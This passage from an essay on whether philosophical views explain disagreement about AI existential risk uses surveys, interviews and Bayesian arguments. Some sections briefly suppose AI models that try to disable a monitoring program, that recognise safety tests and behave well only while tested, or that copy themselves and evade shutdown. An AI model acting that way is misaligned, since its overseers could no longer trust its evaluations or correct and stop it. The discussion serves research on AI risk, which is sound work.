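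The revision sorts 62 optimistic arguments into three groups, about how quickly AI could become powerful, whether people can control it, and whether the real danger is human misuse. Only five depend on the idea that genuine intelligence would rule out a catastrophic goal. One of these is that it is contradictory to imagine an AI brilliant enough to cure cancer but too stupid to see that the cure shouldn't kill everyone. Ten rest on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eight on the claim that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger comes from the people who use it.

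Consciousness rarely came up in this material. Of the revision's 3,215 topic labels, 35 were for AI consciousness and moral status, and 209 were for existential risk. But the original version kept only conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and if the revision did the same, the count could leave out long discussions of the nature of mind.

In the revision, the odds that a guest's conclusion was optimistic rather than neutral were about 1.5 times as high for industry leaders as for academics. Profession could therefore be a confounder for guests' attitudes too.

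### Whether "design or emergence" is a metaphysical view

In the original version, Truong and colleagues reduced 518 causal disagreements to 63 questions and sorted these by hand into 12 themes. They saw the same tension in every theme. Some guests see AI as an artifact that engineers can design to behave as they want, while others see it as the product of a process whose results nobody can fully anticipate. This is Truong and colleagues' interpretation, so the study doesn't show how many guests would accept it as a description of their own position.

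"Emergence" sounds metaphysical, and in philosophy it sometimes is. Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. A traffic jam is weakly emergent because it results entirely from what individual drivers do, even though none of them planned it. A strongly emergent property would not follow from the parts even in principle, and some people think consciousness is like this.

The podcast guests' dispute requires only weak emergence. Truong and colleagues use "emergent" for properties that human designers cannot anticipate, so the term describes the designers as well as the machine. One of Yampolskiy's reasons is that developers discover some of their models' abilities only after releasing them. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which became safe through decades of small improvements. A physicalist or a dualist could side with either of them. By this report's definitions, a view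 on "design or emergence" is mainly a belief about AI systems and how much people can foresee.

One of the 12 themes, "Consciousness Requirements", looks metaphysical, but others are about evidence. In the models' comparison of the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky, the two root disagreements were whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content and whether they are coherent. Truong and colleagues describe this as partly a dispute about what kind of claim counts as evidence. The revision also classifies a few such disputes as "evaluative", including one between the chemist Lee Cronin and Bostrom about whether assigning probabilities is valid at all. The 11% in that category is therefore not all about moral values.

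### What AI researchers said in interviews

Vael Gates's *Interviews* (2022) cover a more ordinary group than podcast guests, who are mostly well known and often invited for their opinions on AI. Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, and chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Field later built a survey around objections from these conversations.

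Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Some of them were probably working out their opinion as they talked.

Researchers' objections were mostly practical. Some said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, test systems before releasing them, or avoid choosing an objective that caused such trouble. Others thought that AI didn't have to be perfectly aligned, or pointed out that humans aren't aligned with each other. Those who thought advanced AI would never arrive most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. None of these objections depends on what a mind is or on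 whether there are moral facts.

About half of the researchers Gates contacted again five or six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Philosophers' views on physicalism and moral realism, by contrast, barely changed in 11 years. If one conversation can change what researchers think about AI risk, most of their opinions on it probably don't depend on deep metaphysical commitments, though people may overstate how much an interview affected them.

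The interviews could still have missed such commitments. Gates asked about timelines, objectives and incentives, not about consciousness or ethics, and sometimes skipped questions when a researcher seemed uninterested. One person assigned most of the labels used to count the answers. Since 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymized transcripts, someone could search the transcripts for metaphysical remarks and check whether the people who made those remarks were more or less worried.

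### Philosophy as a way of reasoning

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasts "Engineering" and "Philosophy" approaches to AI safety, by which he means methods rather than metaphysical views. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments, such as the paperclip maximizer, that don't resemble anything that exists yet.

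Both the engineers and the philosophers expect misaligned objectives to cause trouble, the engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system and the philosophers because of arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But the philosophers are more confident that the problem is serious, and think it could threaten humanity's existence. They may also think that more training data will fix a self-driving car's errors in unfamiliar conditions, and worry more about situations in which humans can't provide the right data even in principle.

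Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side and moved toward the middle because of evidence from engineering itself. Machine-learning systems have repeatedly gained qualitatively new abilities as they grew, and he argued that this record should lead people to expect future systems to differ from current ones in ways that current ones don't reveal. A reader of the follow-up post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, objected that all the evidence for these sudden changes came from experiments. Steinhardt replied that both approaches have strengths, and that he would prefer something closer to an even split than the field's default, which he guessed was 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy.

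The philosophical and engineering approaches differ in their standards of evidence. Someone could take the philosophical approach without being a physicalist or a moral realist, and a dualist could prefer the engineering approach. Steinhardt himself came to take a more abstract risk argument more seriously without, as far as the posts show, changing any view about minds or morality.

*Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* makes a similar distinction and adds three others, based on its author's reading during a PhD rather than on data. One is whether to trust detailed arguments about AI or the track record of broadly similar cases, a question that also divided the tournament's teams. Another is risk tolerance, which probably explains disagreements about policy better than disagreements about p(doom), because two people can agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about whether to accept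 it.

The remaining one is epistemic modesty, or how far people should defer to the opinions of others who are at least as well informed. The post suggests that modest people tend to spread their bets, while people who trust their own judgment may be very confident either that disaster will happen or that it won't. The usual measures could miss this effect. Suppose every modest person gives an estimate of 50%, and the others split evenly between 1% and 99%. You could then predict from modesty exactly who will give an extreme answer, but the correlation between modesty and p(doom) would be zero. The same could be true of a metaphysical view that made people more confident without making them more worried.

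### The case that philosophy underlies the debate

The strongest claims for philosophy's influence come from people who work on both philosophy and technology. One example is the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for what it calls philosopher-builders. Its *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* (2026) argues that the evidence can't settle what to expect, because nobody has seen superintelligence or a machine that most people agree is conscious, and that people therefore rely on philosophy, political intuitions or tribal identity. That seems right but incomplete, since people can also rely on habits of forecasting.

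The essay's five disagreements are about whether language models can be conscious, whether to regulate AI in advance, whether more capable systems will also be better aligned, whether language models can discover new explanations, and whether AI will replace workers. Only the first is plainly metaphysical. The one about alignment involves the orthogonality thesis, but the essay says much of that disagreement depends on whether we are building agents that optimize a specified objective or systems that learn to predict human writing.

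Cosmos Institute also claims that these opinions cluster. Functionalists tend to be optimistic that language models will make discoveries. Biological naturalists, who tie consciousness to living bodies, are often skeptical that larger models will keep improving. People who want precautionary regulation often accept the orthogonality thesis.

If the claim about biological naturalists is true, a view of the mind could affect p(doom) by changing the estimated chance of a technical plateau. In the earlier illustration, a biological naturalist who put the chance of no plateau at 0.5 instead of 0.9 would estimate the chance of catastrophe at about 11% instead of 20%. This effect is larger than that of any metaphysical view in the earlier examples, but it requires the further belief that a machine without consciousness or a living body will also lack dangerous abilities.

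The essay gives no data on how strong these clusters are. It also attributes them to an underlying temperament that tends to produce similar answers to all five questions. If so, temperament is a confounder, which weakens the case that philosophy itself influences risk estimates. The dispositions the essay lists, such as trusting formal arguments over accumulated practice, are close to Steinhardt's contrast. Yaden and Anderson's short personality questionnaire didn't measure dispositions like these.

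### Individual cases

The table lists six people who have taken public positions on both a philosophical question and AI risk. Some of the positions are old, so their dates matter. The estimates also differ in wording. For example, Häggström's covers an existential catastrophe within 100 years, while Yudkowsky's prediction assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

| Person | Philosophical position | Position on risk |
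|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Co-wrote a paper challenging the strong version of the orthogonality thesis (2020) | About 99% (reported in 2025) |
| Olle Häggström | Co-wrote the same paper; skeptical of moral realism (2021) | About 10% (2021) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence and goals are independent (2025) | Superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone (2025) |
| Yann LeCun | Intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate (2024) | Effectively zero (reported in 2025) |
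| John Searle | Running a program can't give a computer a mind | Superintelligent computers deciding to kill us are "not a real danger" (2014) |
| David Chalmers | Some sympathy for dualism (2010) | The end of the human race is a possible danger of an intelligence explosion (2010) |

LeCun and Yudkowsky are at opposite ends of the debate, but they share a premise. In *Why They Disagree*, the models attribute to LeCun the view that an intelligent system doesn't necessarily have a drive for power. Yudkowsky agrees that intelligence doesn't determine what a system wants, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. This reassures LeCun because it leaves engineers free to build systems that don't want power. It worries Yudkowsky because good goals won't appear unless engineers get them right, and he expects them to fail. So whether a person is worried depends on what they think engineers can do,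 rather than on whether they accept the orthogonality thesis.

The same goes for Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute, who accepts that in theory intelligence doesn't have to come with any particular goals. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares about what training does to a neural network. Law argues that a model trained to predict human writing has to learn what people praise and condemn, so further training selects among tendencies that human values have already shaped. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to give a system a slightly wrong goal, and the harm from that mistake to grow with the system's abilities until it is fatal.

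Yampolskiy's case shows that a moral view can be part of someone's reasoning about AI catastrophe and still have little effect on their estimate. The models' reconstruction of one of his arguments has 31 premises. One is that there is no universal ethics and that human values are diverse, which he takes to mean that nobody can align AI with all of humanity. This premise might be a form of anti-realism, or it might only mean that people disagree, which a realist can accept. Yampolskiy also thinks that superintelligence would be unpredictable, that no test could rule out deception, and that a single failure could be fatal. These other reasons would probably keep his estimate very high even if he became a moral realist.

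Some people disagree about metaphysics but roughly agree about risk. Yudkowsky attacked Chalmers's case against physicalism in a 2008 essay, *Zombies! Zombies?*, but both take the possibility of extinction seriously, though Yudkowsky considers it far more likely. Although Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be conscious within a decade, according to the Cosmos Institute.

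The podcast's optimists show a similar contrast in how they relate intelligence to motivation. Five guests separated the two, arguing that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and not from intelligence, so an AI designed by people would have no reason to threaten anyone. Four others linked them, arguing that a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals and could reason about ethics, so it wouldn't pursue a single destructive one. Both groups concluded that AI is unlikely to destroy us.

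LeCun and Law accept that intelligence and goals are separate, yet neither gives a high estimate of catastrophe. Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism but doesn't dismiss the danger. These cases are enough to show that neither view strictly determines a person's estimate. That would not much surprise people who have followed the debate closely, but people sometimes argue as if one philosophical mistake explained everything their opponents believe.

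These six cases can't show whether metaphysical views tend to predict catastrophe estimates. With six people, a correlation would have to be at least 0.81 to be statistically significant even if the sample were random, and these six are famous partly because of their strong opinions. It would also be easy to find two people who share a metaphysical view but disagree about catastrophe, even if such views did predict estimates. If 60 of 100 functionalists and 40 of 100 non-functionalists gave high estimates, the correlation between functionalism and giving a high estimate would be 0.2. There would still be 2,400 possible pairs of functionalists in which one gave a high estimate and the other didn't.

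## Whether evidence can settle these disagreements

In the forecasting tournament, months of argument barely changed people's estimates, yet about half of the researchers Gates followed up with said a single interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Probability theory helps explain when evidence should lead people to agree and when it shouldn't.

### When rational people have to agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before getting any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

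Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had instead tossed the coin four times, with one getting three heads and the other getting one, they would also have started at 2/3 and 1/3, but neither could have told how many tosses the other's number was based on. They would have had to keep exchanging revised numbers until they agreed. A p(doom) on its own also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, since 20% might come from years of study or from one podcast.

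The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that both people commonly know they are in. The first person's estimate is q₁ whatever they might have observed within that set, so the event's probability across the whole set is also q₁. The same reasoning applied to the second person's estimate gives q₂. Both people calculate this probability from the same prior, so q₁ equals q₂.

Aumann's proof depends on the two people sharing a prior. He cites the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that people who had always had the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree "heartily", though they may suspect each other of systematic biases. The proof also needs assumptions that Aumann left unstated. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*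 lists four, including that both people commonly know which prior they share and that each updates on it correctly.

Metaphysical disagreements seem especially likely to involve different priors. Physicalist and dualist philosophers have usually read the same arguments, so they have little private information to exchange.

### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence E should change someone's belief that a catastrophe C is coming:

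$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the evidence, and the fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The skeptics and worried experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 had median estimates of 0.12% and 20%, or odds of about 0.0012 and 0.25. A skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to move from the lower estimate to the higher one. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would be enough, since 2⁸ is 256.

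But a worried expert who saw the same evidence and interpreted it the same way would go from 20% to 98%, so the gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 78. With still more evidence in the same direction, both would approach 100% and their different priors would matter little. But most of the evidence about a catastrophe might not arrive until it is too late to use.

### How the same news can push people apart

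People who follow Bayes' rule can also change their estimates in opposite directions in response to the same evidence. Suppose two people both give catastrophe a 10% chance, and a developer then announces that it caught its newest model trying to disable a monitoring program. One person thinks this news is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't, because it shows that models resist control, and raises their estimate to about 18%. The other thinks the news is half as likely if a catastrophe is coming, because dangerous models would hide such attempts better. That person's estimate falls to about 5%.

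Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can happen even when people agree on how all the relevant factors are related. In their example, two doctors learn that a patient has high cholesterol, which is most likely if the patient has Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. Using invented numbers, suppose the probability of high cholesterol is 80% in those two cases and 20% otherwise. One doctor is 60% sure of Disease 1 and 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. The other is 40% sure of Disease 1 and 10% sure of low blood sugar. After seeing the result, the first doctor is 81% sure of Disease 1 and the second is 19% sure.

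Measuring the blood sugar would fix this. If it were low, the doctors would be 86% and 73% sure of Disease 1.

A metaphysical view could affect how someone interprets evidence about AI. Rapid progress might reassure someone who thinks intelligence brings good values and alarm someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis. *Change My View?* (2026) describes models by Freeborn in which such background beliefs can split rational agents into clusters and more evidence can entrench their disagreement.

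Evidence can also create a link between two opinions. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public evidence that two issues are related can increase disagreement about both. Suppose one person is 60% sure that intelligence is a single general ability, and 60% sure that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Another is 40% sure of each, and both consider the claims unrelated. If they learn that the claims are either both true or both false, the first person becomes 69% sure of each and the second 31%. A survey of many such people would find a strong correlation between their views of intelligence and their forecasts, even though nobody derived the forecast from the view. However, Danenberg also shows that some stronger kinds of polarization are incompatible with Bayesian rationality.

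A standard Bayesian can't expect their opinion to move in a particular direction. As *Rational Polarization* explains, a person's current opinion has to match their estimate of what their rational opinion will be later. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, but is certain that a fellowship in AI safety would rationally raise their estimate to 20%, should already be at 20%. Real people often predict such shifts and don't adjust in advance. The paper argues that this can be rational, but only by giving up the standard Bayesian assumptions.

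### Disagreeing with a peer

Philosophers have a related debate about how to respond when an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at assessing it, disagrees with you. On conciliatory views, you should move toward your peer's opinion, and on the equal-weight version you should give it as much weight as your own. For example, if you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45, you have no obvious reason to trust your own answer more.

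Steadfast views allow you to keep your opinion when a peer disagrees, at least if you assessed the evidence correctly. An intermediate view treats a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence, which counts for a lot when your own reasons are weak and for little when they are strong. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can rationally support more than one opinion, which contradicts Harsanyi's doctrine.

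Econlib's summary of Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* gives a reason to move toward the views of people who disagree with you, since a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. But people who want to compromise still have to choose how to average their estimates. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but averaging them on a logarithmic scale of odds gives 1.7%. They also have to decide whom to treat as a peer. A dualist may think physicalists are so wrong about minds that their forecasts about AI deserve less weight. Metaphysical views could therefore affect estimates indirectly, by changing how much weight a person gives to other people's estimates.

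### What machines can do

Evidence can count against a view only if the view makes some observation less likely. Claims that machines will never be able to do something are the easiest to test, and one of the best known comes from mathematical logic.

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove some arithmetical truth. His proof constructs a sentence that in effect means "I am not provable in this system". If the system could prove this sentence, the sentence would be false. A sound system proves only truths, so it cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

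The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains how the philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in 1961:

1. Any machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence.
3. A human can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the human mind is not that machine.

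Adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

Most experts reject step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and that it is highly implausible that people can always tell whether a system is consistent. Paul Benacerraf added that the system a human mind runs on might be too complicated for us to find its Gödel sentence. Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that nobody could ever solve. He believed the first but acknowledged that his theorems didn't prove it.

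In 2026, AI solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. On November 20, mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

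Such results refute the prediction that computers could never do mathematics that the best human experts cannot. Anyone who gave a low catastrophe estimate partly because they expected AI to stop improving at that level should now raise it.

But the results don't refute Lucas's argument. A proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and Lucas thought machines could produce those. He claimed only that minds are better in one respect, and he said the issue was what minds and machines could do in principle. A machine could prove every theorem humans have proved and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. The objections about consistency are a much better reason to reject the argument than anything AI did in 2026.

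Some critics, such as De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, fall back on the argument that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. The Riemann proof is hard to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 60,000 pages. The complaint is reasonable as a point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it gives no reason to think AI is less risky. An AI that worked out how to break into a bank's computers could still do it even if nobody could follow its 60,000 pages of reasoning.

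Other critics point to abilities that AI may still lack. In *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, the blogger ejhong asked AI models what Penrose might still say requires understanding. One answer was recognizing that a Gödel sentence is true. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Ord and replies that AI solved a major open problem without that ability. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research mostly needs persistence and the ability to connect existing ideas, so AI that can't found new fields could still speed it up enormously. If Patel is right, Penrose's followers could keep their view of the mind and still lose most of their reason to expect a technical plateau.

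### Whether more intelligent machines behave better

The claim that intelligence brings good conduct is harder to test. If newer AI models behave better than older ones, the cause could be greater intelligence or developers' improved ability to train models to behave well. Separating these explanations would require training models of different abilities with the same moral instruction, or with none, and comparing how they behave. Even then, the more capable models might behave better only because they learned more from human writing about what people approve of.

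People also disagree about what good behavior by AIs shows. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026) is a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel, the host, said an important crux between them was how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice".

Some invented numbers show how this crux works. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that one with good goals would pass a safety test 95% of the time. If a model with bad goals could usually recognize the test and behave well during it, it might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would raise your confidence that the model has good goals only from 50% to 51%. If a model with bad goals couldn't recognize the test, it might pass only 30% of the time, and a pass would raise your confidence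 to 76%. So two people could see the same model pass and reasonably reach very different conclusions. But researchers can study whether models recognize tests, so evidence might still help resolve this disagreement, as with the one about blood sugar.

The argument from moral realism concerns a "sufficiently intelligent" system, so whenever a model lies or cheats, a defender can reply that it isn't intelligent enough yet. The argument would be easier to test if defenders said in advance how capable a model has to be before its conduct should improve. Pessimists' views are also hard to test if they attribute every good result to deception.

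Even a clear finding that more capable models behave better wouldn't show that moral facts exist. A model could learn kindness from people the way it learns grammar, and few people think the rules of grammar exist independently of speakers.

### Consciousness

Claims about consciousness may have no behavioral test. A language model trained on millions of descriptions of feelings can convincingly describe feelings of its own whether or not it has any, so its output is weak evidence either way. A functionalist and a follower of Searle might agree about everything a machine does and how it works inside, and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

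A view about consciousness can justify a different forecast of what AI will do only if it makes some behavior more or less likely, and in that case observing AI systems can provide evidence for or against it. For example, an ordinary planning program could refute the claim that only a conscious machine could make long-term plans, provided everyone agreed that the program wasn't conscious.

Evidence may not settle these disagreements in two cases. A metaphysical view might matter only for machines far more advanced than any that exist, and then the evidence could come too late to be useful. A view might also affect what a person counts as a catastrophe, as functionalism can, and testing may never settle whether a machine is really happy.

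### Whether evidence has changed people's estimates

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also had its skeptics and worried experts look for questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the most important was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. AI has become much more capable since then, but being good at mathematics or programming doesn't show that a system has all three abilities. A positive finding also wouldn't show whether AI would do these things unprompted. Still, evaluators can determine whether AI has these abilities without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

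The Harvard event is a small example of argument changing people's estimates. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, then a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI development continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range because respondents chose from broad ranges. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates.

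Those who knew least about the subject beforehand moved the most, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

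This is roughly what one would expect from rational people, since an argument they have already considered shouldn't move them again. But the event had no control group, and Soares is a co-author of the study. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Familiarity wasn't significantly correlated with people's estimates before the event, which is some evidence against Field's idea that skeptics mainly haven't heard the arguments. However, skeptics were probably rare in this audience.

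The shift was also small compared with the disagreements among experts. A person who moved from 50.5% to 56.9% would raise their odds by a factor of about 1.3, whereas a skeptic at 0.12% would have to raise theirs by a factor of 208 to reach 20%. Field's reading passages had even less effect.

Events seem to have changed some forecasts much more. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel also cites the independent evaluator METR, which concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast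 as a year earlier.

Other people drew different conclusions from the same year. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself enough, without more computing power, to make about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely. To move from Erdil's estimate to 50%, a person would need evidence that is four to nine times more likely if such a speedup is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 0.12% to 20% would take far stronger evidence. The disagreement is about how far AI can improve on a fixed supply of computing power, and a physicalist or a dualist could take either side.

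Personal experience also leads people to different conclusions. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes a reader who uses AI every day at work and objects that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI is less useful because it learns poorly on the job, so Patel and the reader may agree about ordinary work and disagree about whether AI research is different.

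These are mostly forecasts of when AI will become very powerful, and an earlier date need not mean a higher p(doom). Kokotajlo told Patel that he doesn't think it likely that we'll all be dead in a couple of years. He does expect people to lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slow down substantially, and that loss of control would count as a catastrophe under some definitions but not others. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a 50% chance of disaster if AI developers press ahead as fast as they can. That condition matters because Christiano wants them to pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many people revised their timelines after METR's report, though many skeptics remained.

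Patel attributes the change in forecast to benchmarks, proofs and research speed, and doesn't mention any new view of minds or morality. If that is typical, metaphysical views don't commit people to a particular forecast.

Metaphysical views could still explain some of the difference between people's estimates, even if news changes those estimates. Suppose functionalists start by putting the chance of catastrophe at 20% and everyone else at 5%, and some news doubles everyone's odds. The functionalists move to 33% and the others to about 10%. Everyone's estimate has changed without any change in metaphysics, yet functionalism predicts who is more worried just as well as before.

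A better test would be to ask people about both their metaphysical views and their catastrophe estimates, then ask them for new estimates after a surprising result such as the Riemann proof. If physicalists and dualists with similar jobs and initial estimates reacted differently to the same news, as the two doctors did to the same test result, that would suggest their metaphysics affects how they interpret evidence about AI.
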